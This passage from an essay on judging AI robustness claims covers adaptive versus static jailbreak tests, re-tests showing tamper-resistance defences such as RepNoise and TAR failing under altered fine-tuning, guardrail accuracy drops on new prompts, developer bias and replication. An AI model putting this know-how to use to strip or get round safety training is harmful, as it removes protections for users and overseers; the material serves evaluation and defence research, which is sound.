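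## Whether the test was hard enough

A developer can grade every response correctly, subtract the original model's score and still publish a misleading figure because the attacks were weak. Someone who calls a model robust to jailbreaks is making a claim about the worst case, namely that no jailbreak an attacker could realistically use will work often. A test covers only some of those jailbreaks. If $A$ is the set of attacks that the claim covers, $T$ is the set that the developer tried and $s(a)$ is the success rate of attack $a$, then

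$$\max_{a \in T} s(a) \le \max_{a \in A} s(a)$$

Apart from chance and grading errors, a test can underestimate how often the strongest available attack would succeed, but it can't overestimate it. Two models that each defend against 95% of attempts in the same test may therefore differ in ways that only a harder test would show. One might do equally well against every other attack, while the other might fail nine times in ten against an attack that the developer never tried.

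### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive test, the tester studies the defence and revises the attacks until they work or time runs out. De Guzman's main test was static, because he sent the same three prompts 500 times each. When he reworded one of them, the defence rate fell to 33.4%.

A real attacker has no reason to stick to the list in a static test, although such tests are easy to run and repeat and let readers compare models. Researchers learned this from image classifiers. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that a family of defences seemed robust because the tests were faulty, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues made it a requirement to adapt the attack to the defence. But *SoK* (2025), a review of defences against backdoors (hidden triggers that someone plants in a model during training),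 found that only about 58% of the proposals considered an adaptive attacker.

Language model defences can perform far worse in re-tests than their developers reported. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had been reported by their developers to have attack success rates near zero. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another re-test, which covered eight defences against malicious instructions hidden in outside content. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of them.

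An adaptive test can still be weak, because its quality depends on the tester's skill and effort. For example, a developer might try a few attack variations for an afternoon and then give up.

### Two defences tested again

The most detailed re-test concerns attacks that change a model's weights, which de Guzman's prompts did not do. Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it again to remove its safety training, and several research groups have tried to build models that resist this. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested two such defences, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

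RepNoise trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text resembles random noise, which should leave an attacker with little to recover. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-chat against six versions of a fine-tuning attack in *Representation Noising* (2024). On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74 after the attacks, and the defended model scored between 0.08 and 0.13. They also said the defence was still ineffective in some areas.

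TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues claimed in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that attackers could not remove its safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They tested it against up to 28 adversaries, each with a different combination of training settings and data. Their main measure was a multiple-choice exam on subjects close to weapons research, where a low score means the model has kept its restrictions. On the biosecurity questions, the undefended model got 70.5% right. After the attacks, the TAR model got about a third right on average, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

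Qi and colleagues used the models that both groups had released, and changed small parts of the tests.

| Defence | Change to the test | New result |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Five runs of the same attack with different seeds | At two of three attack strengths, the most harmful run nearly matched the undefended model |
| RepNoise | Standard training software in place of the original code | About as vulnerable as the undefended model |
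| RepNoise | Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples | Much of the harmful behaviour returned |
| TAR | Five runs of each of three original attacks | The best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%; originally two had failed and one had reached about 45% |
| TAR | Fine-tuning on data unrelated to weapons | Most of the lost accuracy returned |
| TAR, first version | Questions in the model's usual chat format | Accuracy above 45% with no attack at all, up from about 25% |

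The original figures were correct, and for both defences they fell within the range of the five new runs. The RepNoise code had kept the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result, and Qi and colleagues got the published numbers when they also fixed the order. But an attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result, just as they can retry a prompt. The variation between attack runs comes from the attacker's training and is separate from the variation between a developer's own training runs.

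The last row of the table shows a different problem, because nobody attacked the model. Evaluators usually run this exam by checking which of the letters A to D the model rates most likely as its next word. In the chat format, the model mostly wrote free text that didn't begin with a letter, so Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o and human readers work out which answer it had given. Those answers showed that the model still had knowledge the standard test had failed to detect.

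The TAR developers found biology text in the data meant to preserve the model's other knowledge, so they released a second version. This version passed the chat-format test but often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original model. Part of its low exam score may therefore have come from general damage to the model.

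Averaging also made TAR look stronger. Of the 28 adversaries, 20 were variations on one method with one dataset. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that one common fine-tuning technique largely broke the defence, but only two of the 28 adversaries used it, so it had little weight in the average.

Qi and colleagues then looked into why some attacks on TAR failed and chose new settings based on what they found. The revised attack worked consistently. This was fully adaptive testing, and testing against the 28 prepared adversaries was not a substitute for it.

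### One protocol for many models

Developers of these defences have mostly tested them in different ways, which makes the results hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models against the same nine kinds of tampering, two of which were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. For each model and attack, they searched over 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general exam, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search could pick settings that badly damaged the model. In one case, a model's exam accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, which would leave an attacker with a model that was willing to help but much less capable.

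All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. Five were defended versions of one Llama model, using weights that the defences' developers had released. The undefended version reached 0.88 and the TAR version reached 0.76. However, the TAR version's exam accuracy before any attack was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model, partly because the TAR version often ignored the requested answer format.

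Keeping the highest of up to 40 scores probably makes each figure slightly too high, since some of the top-scoring runs were lucky. The undefended models went through the same search, so this doesn't explain why the defended ones did so badly. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but preliminary tests on two larger ones gave similar results.

Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Continuing an attack for longer can be enough to overcome a defence. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested this on six defences in *A Few Steps Further*. Harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs, though one defence kept it low on one of the four models.

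### Prompts the developer has already seen

A test can also be too easy because the developer built the model with the same attacks in mind. Each time a developer fixes a weakness that a prompt exposed and then tests that prompt again, the result becomes a worse guide to other prompts. Developers can avoid this by using held-out prompts, which they keep out of training and don't look at until the final test. Tamirisa and colleagues added some attacks to their test after those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. This made the test broader, but they had presumably improved the method with those attacks in mind. The same concern applies to De Guzman, who used jailbreak prompts to guide his later training.

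In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that he had written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% accuracy on those to 33.8% on the new ones, a gap of 57.2 points. The smallest gap was 6.5 points, for a model that was right on only 56.2% of the public prompts.

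These gaps can come from the mix of prompts as well as from worse detection of harm. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, while all but ten of the new ones were harmful. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will get the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy will fall on the new set even if it is no worse at spotting harm. The published totals allow a rough estimate for harmful prompts alone, assuming that each model did as well on the ten harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts in general. By that estimate, Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 91% of the harmful public prompts and 30% of the harmful new ones, so it was much worse at spotting harm in the new set. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about 22% and 19%, so its published gap of 26 points comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts.

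The reason for Qwen3Guard's drop is less clear. The model may have trained on the public prompts, but Young says he can't prove this. His new prompts also differed in style, because many of the public ones were openly harmful, while his often presented the request as business or research. He acknowledges that he may have favoured styles he expected to work. New prompts written in the same style as the public ones could separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. If accuracy still fell sharply, the model had probably learned the public collections too closely.

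A small project can hold out test prompts with almost no extra work. Before training, the developer can set aside whole types of attack, since a reworded version of a training prompt is hardly new. It is even better if someone else writes the final prompts and the developer runs them only once.

### Whether the re-tests are fair

Researchers who re-test defences may choose ones they expect to break, so the failure rate among re-tested defences could be higher than the rate for defences in general. Qi and colleagues say they picked RepNoise and TAR because both papers clearly defined the attacks they covered and stated when the defence would fail. Such careful work suggests that the two were not obviously easy targets. Hossain and colleagues built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. On two of those models, four of the seven defences left average harmfulness within 0.04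 of the undefended level. Neither group drew a random sample, so we can't use their results to estimate how likely an untested defence is to fail. The results show that a defence can pass its developers' own extensive tests and still fail when someone else changes a few details. Most small projects test far less than TAR's developers did.

A more serious objection is that the attackers in these studies have the weights, plenty of time and a good knowledge of machine learning, which most users don't. Many people who weaken a model's safety training do it by accident, and a defence that prevents this is useful even if an expert could remove it. Qi and colleagues accept this. They compare such a defence to a safe with a TL-15 label, which means only that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

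A narrow claim about robustness can survive a harder test. Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defences against a much weaker attack, which used little training and mostly harmless data, and then searched again for the best attack settings. Under the weak attack, a defence called Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every combination they tried. A developer could honestly claim that Booster can protect the first model from mild tampering, but not that it makes the model tamper-proof.

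A test can also be too hard to distinguish between defences. *INSEP* (2026) compares defences against abliteration, which edits a model's weights to suppress refusals. Under a short fine-tuning attack, harmfulness for every defence was within 0.07 of the undefended model's, whereas under the worst abliteration attack it differed by as much as 0.83 between defences. The researchers therefore left fine-tuning attacks out of the main comparison, and the paper states that a defence that passes its tests may not resist fine-tuning. A paper that ranks defences can reasonably omit an attack that defeats all of them if it tells readers, but the omission would be misleading if the paper called the top-ranked defence robust.

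The objection about unlimited attackers is weaker for a score like de Guzman's. Rewording a prompt takes no special access or training, so a robustness claim that excluded rewording would cover hardly any real attackers.

### Questions to ask about a published test

A reader can judge how demanding a test was without running it, if the write-up answers these questions:

- Did the attacks work on the original model? In *INSEP*, the researchers first demonstrated every attack on an undefended model. An attack that fails there too can't show that the defence works.
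- What could the attacker see and change? A score for resisting prompts is no evidence about someone who retrains the weights, and the reverse is also true.
- Did anyone revise the attacks after they failed, and how long did they keep trying? People are often better at this than automated attacks, according to *The Attacker Moves Second*, so a small project can make real progress by hand.
- Was the success rate still rising when the test stopped? Zloczower and colleagues repeat advice from Carlini and colleagues to plot success against the attacker's effort and check that doubling the effort makes no difference. If the curve is still climbing, the final score mainly reflects where the developer stopped.
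- Which prompts had the developer seen before the final test? If the answer is all of them, the score is closer to a training result.
- Is there a separate result for each attack? A reader needs the worst one, and should check whether a long list consists mostly of variations on a single method.
- Did the defence have only the information it would have in real use? Zhang and colleagues point out that stronger attacks would not have exposed the error they found, where the testing code showed a guardrail the undisguised request. A reader has to look for that kind of mistake in the code.

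## How a developer's interest affects the score

Developers who test their own model choose the attacks, mark the answers and decide which figure to publish. They usually have a conflict of interest, because they have a reason to want a high figure whether or not it is accurate. The reason can be financial, if they hope to sell the model or win a grant. It can also be professional, since a striking score helps with a paper or a job application. Developers can also be attached to a theory. Someone who has spent a year on an idea about how models learn to behave will want the idea to work.

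A conflict of interest can bias a score even when the developer is honest. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) notes that such biases don't necessarily reflect a lack of moral integrity. An honest developer makes dozens of judgement calls, and if most of them slightly favour a higher score, the score rises. De Guzman had a theory at stake, since his method rests on the idea that a model can learn from stories about an AI that masters its evil side, but he still published the 33.4%.

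### From preference to percentage

*Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports that researchers who conducted a large review of drug trials named several ways a sponsor can influence a study: the framing of the question, the design, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. A developer testing its own model's robustness has much the same opportunities.

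A developer's interest first affects the choice of test. Developers may choose easy attacks without meaning to, because the attacks that come to mind most easily are often the ones that inspired the defence. De Guzman trained his model on stories about an AI that turns evil, then tested it by asking whether it would kill humans. That question follows naturally from his theory, but it was probably easier for his model than a request to be offensive.

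The developer also decides when to stop checking and testing. Developers are more likely to look for bugs after a disappointing score than after a pleasing one, so errors that lower the score get fixed more often than errors that raise it. Repeating a test until it comes out well also inflates the score. Suppose a model's true defence rate is 65% and the developer hopes for 70%. A batch of 100 independent attempts will reach 70% about 17% of the time. If the developer runs a fresh batch after each disappointment, the chance of reaching 70% within five batches is about 61%.

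Favourable grading of unclear responses can also raise the score. If a tenth of the responses are unclear and a neutral grader would count half of those as defences, a developer who counts 80% of them as defences raises the score by three percentage points. In a set of 1,500 responses, that means grading 45 more of them as defences.

Wording can mislead readers without changing the score. "The model resisted 67.8% of attempts with three prompts" and "the model resists jailbreaks" can both describe the same test. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites the concern that companies may present findings with more certainty than the evidence warrants because this makes them look more credible.

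### Publishing the best of several runs

Choosing which training run to publish is the easiest of these effects to calculate. Suppose a developer trains $n$ models with the same recipe and their scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best score will on average be

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + c_n \sigma, \qquad c_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \, dx$$

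where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The table gives the inflation for runs that vary with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Runs | $c_n$ | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 points |

If a training recipe produces models with an average defence rate of 65%, a developer who trained ten models and reported the best would publish a score of about 69.6%. Training only three and reporting the best would produce more than half of that 4.6-point inflation.

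The published score is 4.6 points too high as an estimate of the recipe's average result. It may overstate the robustness of the model that people download by less, because the best run may have produced a model that really is better. If half of the variance between runs comes from real differences between the models and half from luck in the test, a fresh test of the chosen model would on average keep half of the gain, or 2.3 points.

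An error of this size would hardly affect de Guzman's main claim. Taking 4.6 points off 67.8% leaves about 63%, still far above a baseline near zero, if that baseline is right. But the error would be more than three times the 1.3-point difference on BetterDAN that his website treats as a sign of a plateau.

Readers can rarely tell how many runs a developer made. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only four mentioned more than one training run or gave a spread across runs, and none of the 26 published since 2024 did. Language models classified the reports, and no person has checked the classifications yet. The counts also show how often developers disclose multiple runs, not how often they inflate scores. Many of these teams probably had only one full run to report, since each extra run costs a whole training budget.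 Türkoğlu suggests that teams with only one run at least say so.

Fine-tuning a small model is much cheaper than pretraining a large one, so a lone developer is more likely to have several runs to choose from. The same calculation applies to checkpoints, system prompts and sampling temperatures if the developer tried several and published the best result. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, though, so choosing the best of ten inflates the score less than choosing the best of ten separate runs.

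### How much a good score should change a reader's mind

Readers can use Bayes' rule to account for the developer's interest without guessing whether the developer is honest. They need three numbers: the chance they would have given the defence of being robust before seeing the score, the chance that a robust defence would get a good score, and the chance that a weak one would.

Suppose one in five defences of this kind is robust, and a robust one scores well 90% of the time. If the developer picked the attacks, graded the answers and chose the run, a weak defence might score well half the time. After a good score, the chance that the defence is robust is then

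$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.90}{0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.50} \approx 31\%$$

If the test was strict enough that a weak defence would score well only 5% of the time, the same score gives

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.90}{0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.05} \approx 82\%$$

Although the published percentage could be identical in the two cases, a developer's interest matters because it tends to make that percentage easier for a weak defence to reach.

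A developer can also weaken the evidence from a strict test by reporting only the best of several tries. A weak defence with a 5% chance of passing each of ten independent tries has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. A robust defence would almost certainly pass at least once too, so a good score should leave the reader about 38% confident that the defence is robust, rather than the 82% justified by a single try.

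These inputs are all illustrative, because nobody has measured what share of fine-tuned models are robust or how often weak ones pass their developers' tests. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) discusses Bayesian methods for updating risk estimates with evidence from benchmarks and adversarial tests, and lists getting well-calibrated numbers from experts as a challenge. A reader can at least try several plausible values for each to see which input the conclusion depends on.

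### What sponsorship does in medicine

Researchers have measured the effect of having an interest in a study's result far more thoroughly in medicine than in AI. The main source is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

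| Outcome, sponsored against other studies | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the independent studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. The data on harmful side effects were too sparse to show a difference.

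Part of the gap could have an innocent cause, since companies may mostly pay for trials of products that already look promising. This explains the last row of the table less well, because testing a promising drug should lead to good results without making a paper's conclusions less consistent with them.

Sponsored studies did not differ from other studies on most standard checks for bias, and they did better on blinding. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said in a University of Sydney (2017) announcement that researchers had no validated way to detect such subtle biases. A robustness write-up could likewise satisfy every item on a disclosure checklist and still favour its author's method.

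*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a later analysis, found a similar pattern. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and in 80% of trials with mixed funding. But *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger effects in animal studies of cholesterol drugs when industry was not the sponsor. Even there, the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies and in 21 of 28 others, although a gap of that size could just about be due to chance.

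### When the inventor is the tester

A lone developer has no sponsor and is more like an inventor testing their own invention than a company paying for a trial. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) studied this situation in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*. They compared designers' studies of their own tools with other people's studies, for nine tools that prisons and psychiatric hospitals use to estimate whether a person will commit violence. The data covered 30,165 people in 104 samples.

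The measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds that a tool flags someone who later offends by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A tool no better than chance would score 1. The average was 6.22 in the designers' own studies and 3.08 in independent ones.

The evidence is weaker than the size of that gap suggests. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers. When Singh and colleagues grouped people at moderate risk with those at low risk instead of high risk, they found no clear effect. Three researchers who had helped design two of the tools also found no clear effect in an earlier review, but that review included no statistical test.

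There are also harmless explanations. Designers may train their raters better and follow the manual more closely, or they may study people similar to those they built the tool for. A less harmless possibility is that they leave disappointing studies unpublished. None of the 25 studies with a designer or translator of the tool among their authors declared this as a conflict of interest, although six of the 16 journals involved asked for such declarations.

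Some later reviewers have therefore excluded studies by a tool's developers. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* left them out of its main analysis. This left nothing to analyse for two of the tools, because only their developers had published eligible validation studies. The same rule would leave nothing to analyse for most small fine-tuned models.

### How far the comparison carries

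Comparable measurements for AI are scarce. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* draws on medicine and nutrition science to explain why such conflicts matter in language research. The nearest evidence on robustness comes from re-tests such as that of Nasr and colleagues, who broke most of the 12 defences they attacked. But they also adapted their attacks to each defence, so the gap between their figures and the developers' reflects skill and effort as well as interest. To isolate the effect of interest, developers and outsiders would have to test the same models with the same time, budget and instructions.

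The medical evidence gives readers reason to suspect that developers' robustness scores are biased in the developers' favour, but it can't be used to correct them. Dividing a score by 1.27 would be a mistake, because that ratio measures how often results favour the sponsor, not how large the results are.

The effect could be larger in AI than in drug trials. Regulators oversee drug trials, which usually follow a registered plan, while a developer who fine-tunes a model at home can change anything at any time. But the effect could also be smaller, because outsiders can often repeat a robustness test in a few days, which they can't do with a drug trial. A developer who expects someone to rerun the test has good reason to be careful, though that expectation is weak for an obscure model.

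### In defence of developers, and against outsiders

Developers usually know their systems better than anyone else. They know which prompt format the model expects and where it is likely to break, while a stranger who loads the weights with the wrong settings may score a broken setup. The review *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* similarly notes that developers commonly take part in early studies of their own tools, and that this often reflects expertise. It does not accuse them of bad intent, but still calls independent replication essential.

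Results that go against a developer's interest deserve extra trust. Developers who hoped for a high score have strong reason to check a low one for mistakes, so a low score they still report has probably been checked carefully. For that reason, de Guzman's 33.4% is more believable than his 67.8% as a report of what happened in each test. This extra trust doesn't extend to the rest of the write-up, and admitting one weakness can make an author seem so candid that readers stop checking the stronger claims.

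Outside evaluators have interests too. A researcher who breaks a well-known defence has a better paper than one who fails to, and a paid auditor may want the client to hire them again. Proposals for auditing frontier companies face the same problem. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes firms that could sell a client both fine-tuning data and an evaluation of the resulting model, which gives them an incentive to design tests that favour the client's model. The paper suggests that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring such conflicts.

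Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) write in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that AI companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework". All five list an affiliation with Forum AI, which builds outside evaluations, and they present their own method as the answer. They also report the accuracy of their own automated graders. This doesn't make their argument wrong, but the same argument would apply to Forum AI's assessment of its own work.

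It is therefore more sensible to compare particular tests than to contrast biased developers with neutral outsiders. Similar results from two testers with opposite interests are more convincing than either result alone.

### One developer's precautions

Yang (2026) directly addresses this problem in *AgentTrust*, calling it "self-refereeing". AgentTrust is a guardrail that inspects each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a file, and decides whether to allow it, warn about it, block it or send it for review. Yang, an independent researcher, wrote both the rules and the test scenarios, and reports that AgentTrust reached the correct verdict on 95.0% of 300 scenarios and 96.7% of another 630.

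Yang took three precautions. Some of the 300 scenarios use made-up web addresses, so Yang moved the four rules that recognise those addresses into a separate file and left them out of the headline score. The larger set of 630 scenarios covers tools and programming languages that the set of 300 doesn't. Yang also released the scenarios, labels and testing code, and invited others to write their own scenarios and dispute the labels.

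Setting the four rules aside worked. The score on the smaller set would have been 97.0% with them, but Yang chose to report the lower figure first.

The larger set is less independent than its description suggests, because Yang wrote both the scenarios and the rules they test. Yang sensibly froze the rules before writing the scenarios, but then added a rule whenever a scenario exposed a gap and kept that scenario in the test. Yang acknowledges that the 96.7% isn't a score on unseen attacks. The score from the first run, before Yang added any rules, would have been better evidence of how AgentTrust handles new attacks.

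The paper also gives the accuracy on the same 630 scenarios as 96.7% in one table and 95.4% in two others, a difference of about eight scenarios. Yang's explanation of the gap between 95.0% and 97.0% covers only the smaller set. A breakdown by type of action implies roughly 95%, which fits the lower figure, but the abstract gives the higher one. This may be a simple oversight that an outside reader would probably have caught.

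Yang kept the result files private, but anyone can reproduce the results by rerunning the test, because AgentTrust's rules give the same output every time. A rerun won't reveal mistaken labels, though. Yang labelled the smaller set alone, using a written rule, and recommends that outsiders check the labels but doesn't report that any have. Yang also used that set to develop AgentTrust's rules, so the comparison on it favours AgentTrust, which scored 95.0% against 82.3% for a general language model with a short prompt.

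Yang does report an unfavourable result. AgentTrust's detector for multi-step attacks, one of the paper's four advertised capabilities, made no measurable difference on either set. Yang attributes this to the scenarios, which test single actions. This explanation is plausible but has not yet been tested. Yang also states that a commercial licence is available, which discloses a possible financial interest.

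These precautions are better than those in many small projects, but they aren't enough to support a claim about new attacks, because the developer still chooses the scenarios and decides which answers are correct.

### What a lone developer can afford

A developer who works alone needs a second person to help with testing, but doesn't have to pay one. Two such developers can write test prompts for each other. Each should freeze the model before seeing the other's prompts, and run them only once. They can also exchange shuffled responses for blind grading. Friends may go easy on each other, so it helps to swap with someone who doubts the method.

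Before the final test, the developer can publish a dated plan. It should state the exact claim, the number of prompts and tries, the grading rule, when testing will stop, which run will provide the headline score, and what score would count as failure. If the prompts are too dangerous to post, the developer can publish a hash of the prompt file (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file) and share the file privately later.

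*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, fixed limits for its results in advance and reported three predictions as failures instead of rewording them. For one of the three, the estimate was close to the predicted zero, but the margin of error was too wide to confirm the prediction. Without limits set in advance, the researchers could easily have called that result a success.

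A plan takes an afternoon to write, but it can't prove that the developer didn't run the test in private first. This is another reason to use prompts that the developer has never seen. Goldfarb and colleagues follow a rule that is easy to copy. They lock their core test set before each run and don't change it in response to a model's performance.

A developer can report every run in one table that lists each model trained, its score and, if it was dropped, the reason. A claim about the training recipe should lead with the average score. A developer who wants to promote the best model should test it again on new prompts and publish the new score, which removes the part of the gain that came from luck.

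The developer should also invite critics to break the defence, state what would count as a break and where to report it, and promise to add any confirmed break to the model's download page. An open invitation to attack an obscure model will probably get no reply, so it is better to write to two or three people who have broken similar models and ask each for an hour of their time.

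## What an independent replication requires

A robustness score has no independent support until someone other than the developer repeats the work, however careful the developer was. That might mean re-grading some saved responses in an afternoon or spending weeks rebuilding the model from its written description.

### Five levels of checking

The table lists five levels of checking, from the least work to the most. The costs are rough estimates for a model about the size of GPT-2 XL.

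| Level | Materials needed | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Re-grade the released responses | Responses, prompts and grading rule | Under two hours per reader for 200 responses |
| 2. Re-run the released checkpoint on the same prompts | Weights, exact prompts and sampling settings | A few hours of computing, plus grading |
| 3. Run it on new prompts | Weights and a clear statement of which attacks the claim covers | Several days, mostly for writing prompts and grading |
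| 4. Retrain from the released data with new seeds | Starting model, datasets, code and settings | Perhaps a day of computing for five models, plus grading |
| 5. Rebuild from the written description | The description alone | Several weeks, mostly for writing the data |

Re-grading the model's original responses tests only the grading and the arithmetic. The replicator should apply the developer's rule before their own, because a different score under the developer's rule suggests mistakes, while a different score under a new rule may only reflect a stricter idea of harm. The developer should release the scoring script as well as the responses. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) describes a study whose raw ratings were available without the scoring script. Two teams wrote their own scripts and got different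 scores from the same ratings.

A replicator re-runs the checkpoint to test whether the released weights behave as the developer reported. If de Guzman and a replicator each collected 1,500 responses to his three prompts, chance alone would produce a gap of no more than about 3.3 points between their scores 95% of the time. A larger gap can still come from something like the wrong prompt format or a system prompt that the developer forgot to mention, so the replicator should ask about the setup before announcing a failure.

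Running the model on new prompts tests whether the score holds beyond the developer's list. If a re-run on the developer's prompts reproduces the score but new prompts do not, the published score is correct but the developer's claim was too broad. This level of replication is the most useful for anyone who plans to use the model.

Retraining with new seeds tests the training procedure. If the new models score much lower, the published model may have come from a lucky run, or the released materials may lack something important.

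Rebuilding the method from its description, with new data, code and weights, tests the idea behind it. Success would be impressive, but a failure would be hard to interpret because the description may omit the detail that made the method work. De Guzman's *RLLMv3.2 3* page lists a failed variant in which he replaced a single dataset, about truth, with questions and answers. If that swap caused the failure, someone who writes new versions of all ten datasets could easily lose whatever the method depends on.

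Passing a later level doesn't make up for skipping an earlier one. When de Guzman retrained his model with extra stories, he tested it on jailbreaks he had used before, so he learned something about the recipe but nothing about how the model handles new jailbreaks. Anyone who retrains or rebuilds a model should also test it on new prompts.

### What makes a replication independent

Whether a replication is independent depends not only on who ran it but also on who chose the prompts, who graded the responses, who paid, and who could have stopped publication.

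The replicator or a third person should choose the prompts. At the first two levels, the developer has already chosen them, so even a complete stranger who re-runs the test doesn't check that choice. The blind graders should be neither the developer nor the replicator, because the replicator may also want a particular result.

Payment from the developer is less of a problem if the amount doesn't depend on the result, such as when the developer covers the computing costs in advance. Under the strict definition from Longpre and colleagues, that payment might still make the test second-party, and the replicator should disclose it. For a small open model, the computing costs only a few dollars, which replicators can often pay themselves.

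The replicator must be free to publish without the developer's approval, though it would be fair to give the developer two weeks to read a draft, point out errors and write a reply. The replicator should also promise to publish even if the score holds up, since otherwise readers would mostly hear about failed replications.

The developer can still help with an independent replication. The replicator can reasonably ask for the prompt format and settings in writing before the test. Help after a bad result is riskier, because the two sides may keep adjusting the setup until the score matches the original. If they find a real error, the replicator should publish the results from before and after the correction.

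### What happened when outsiders re-measured maths models

Many teams fine-tuned small models to solve maths problems and reported large gains, but they used different software, temperatures and numbers of attempts. For a large project reported in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-ran released checkpoints under one protocol. They used the same testing software throughout, on rented cloud machines with one A100 graphics card each, and gave each model the settings and prompt format that suited it.

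Each model attempted six sets of problems. It attempted the three sets from the AIME and AMC competitions ten times with different seeds, and the other three sets three times. The seeds control only how the model samples its answers, so every run of a given model used the same weights.

The table shows results for four models that other teams built from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B with a form of reinforcement learning. The first row gives the starting model's score, and the other rows give the change from it in percentage points.

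| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 71.5% | 52.4% |
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | +0.4 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | +2.4 | −2.3 | −0.6 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +4.7 | +3.1 |

The developers of the three Open-RS models reported gains of 10% to 15% on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR did improve significantly, so their protocol could detect a real gain. Models fine-tuned on worked solutions from larger models also kept their gains. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for its starting model.

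The 2025 AIME problems also tested models on newer prompts. A model called LIMR beat its starting model by 10 points on the 2024 problems but scored about a point below it on the 2025 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute results like this to overfitting, meaning the training suited the older problems too closely. Someone who re-ran LIMR only on the 2024 problems would have confirmed its gain without finding that it didn't carry over to the 2025 problems.

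Small differences in setup also changed the scores. On AIME 2024, the same Open-RS model's scores differed by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Another model scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another, although a third model scored 26.6% with both. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score of a single run by more than three points. A replication that misses a published score by a few points therefore doesn't necessarily show that the published score is wrong.

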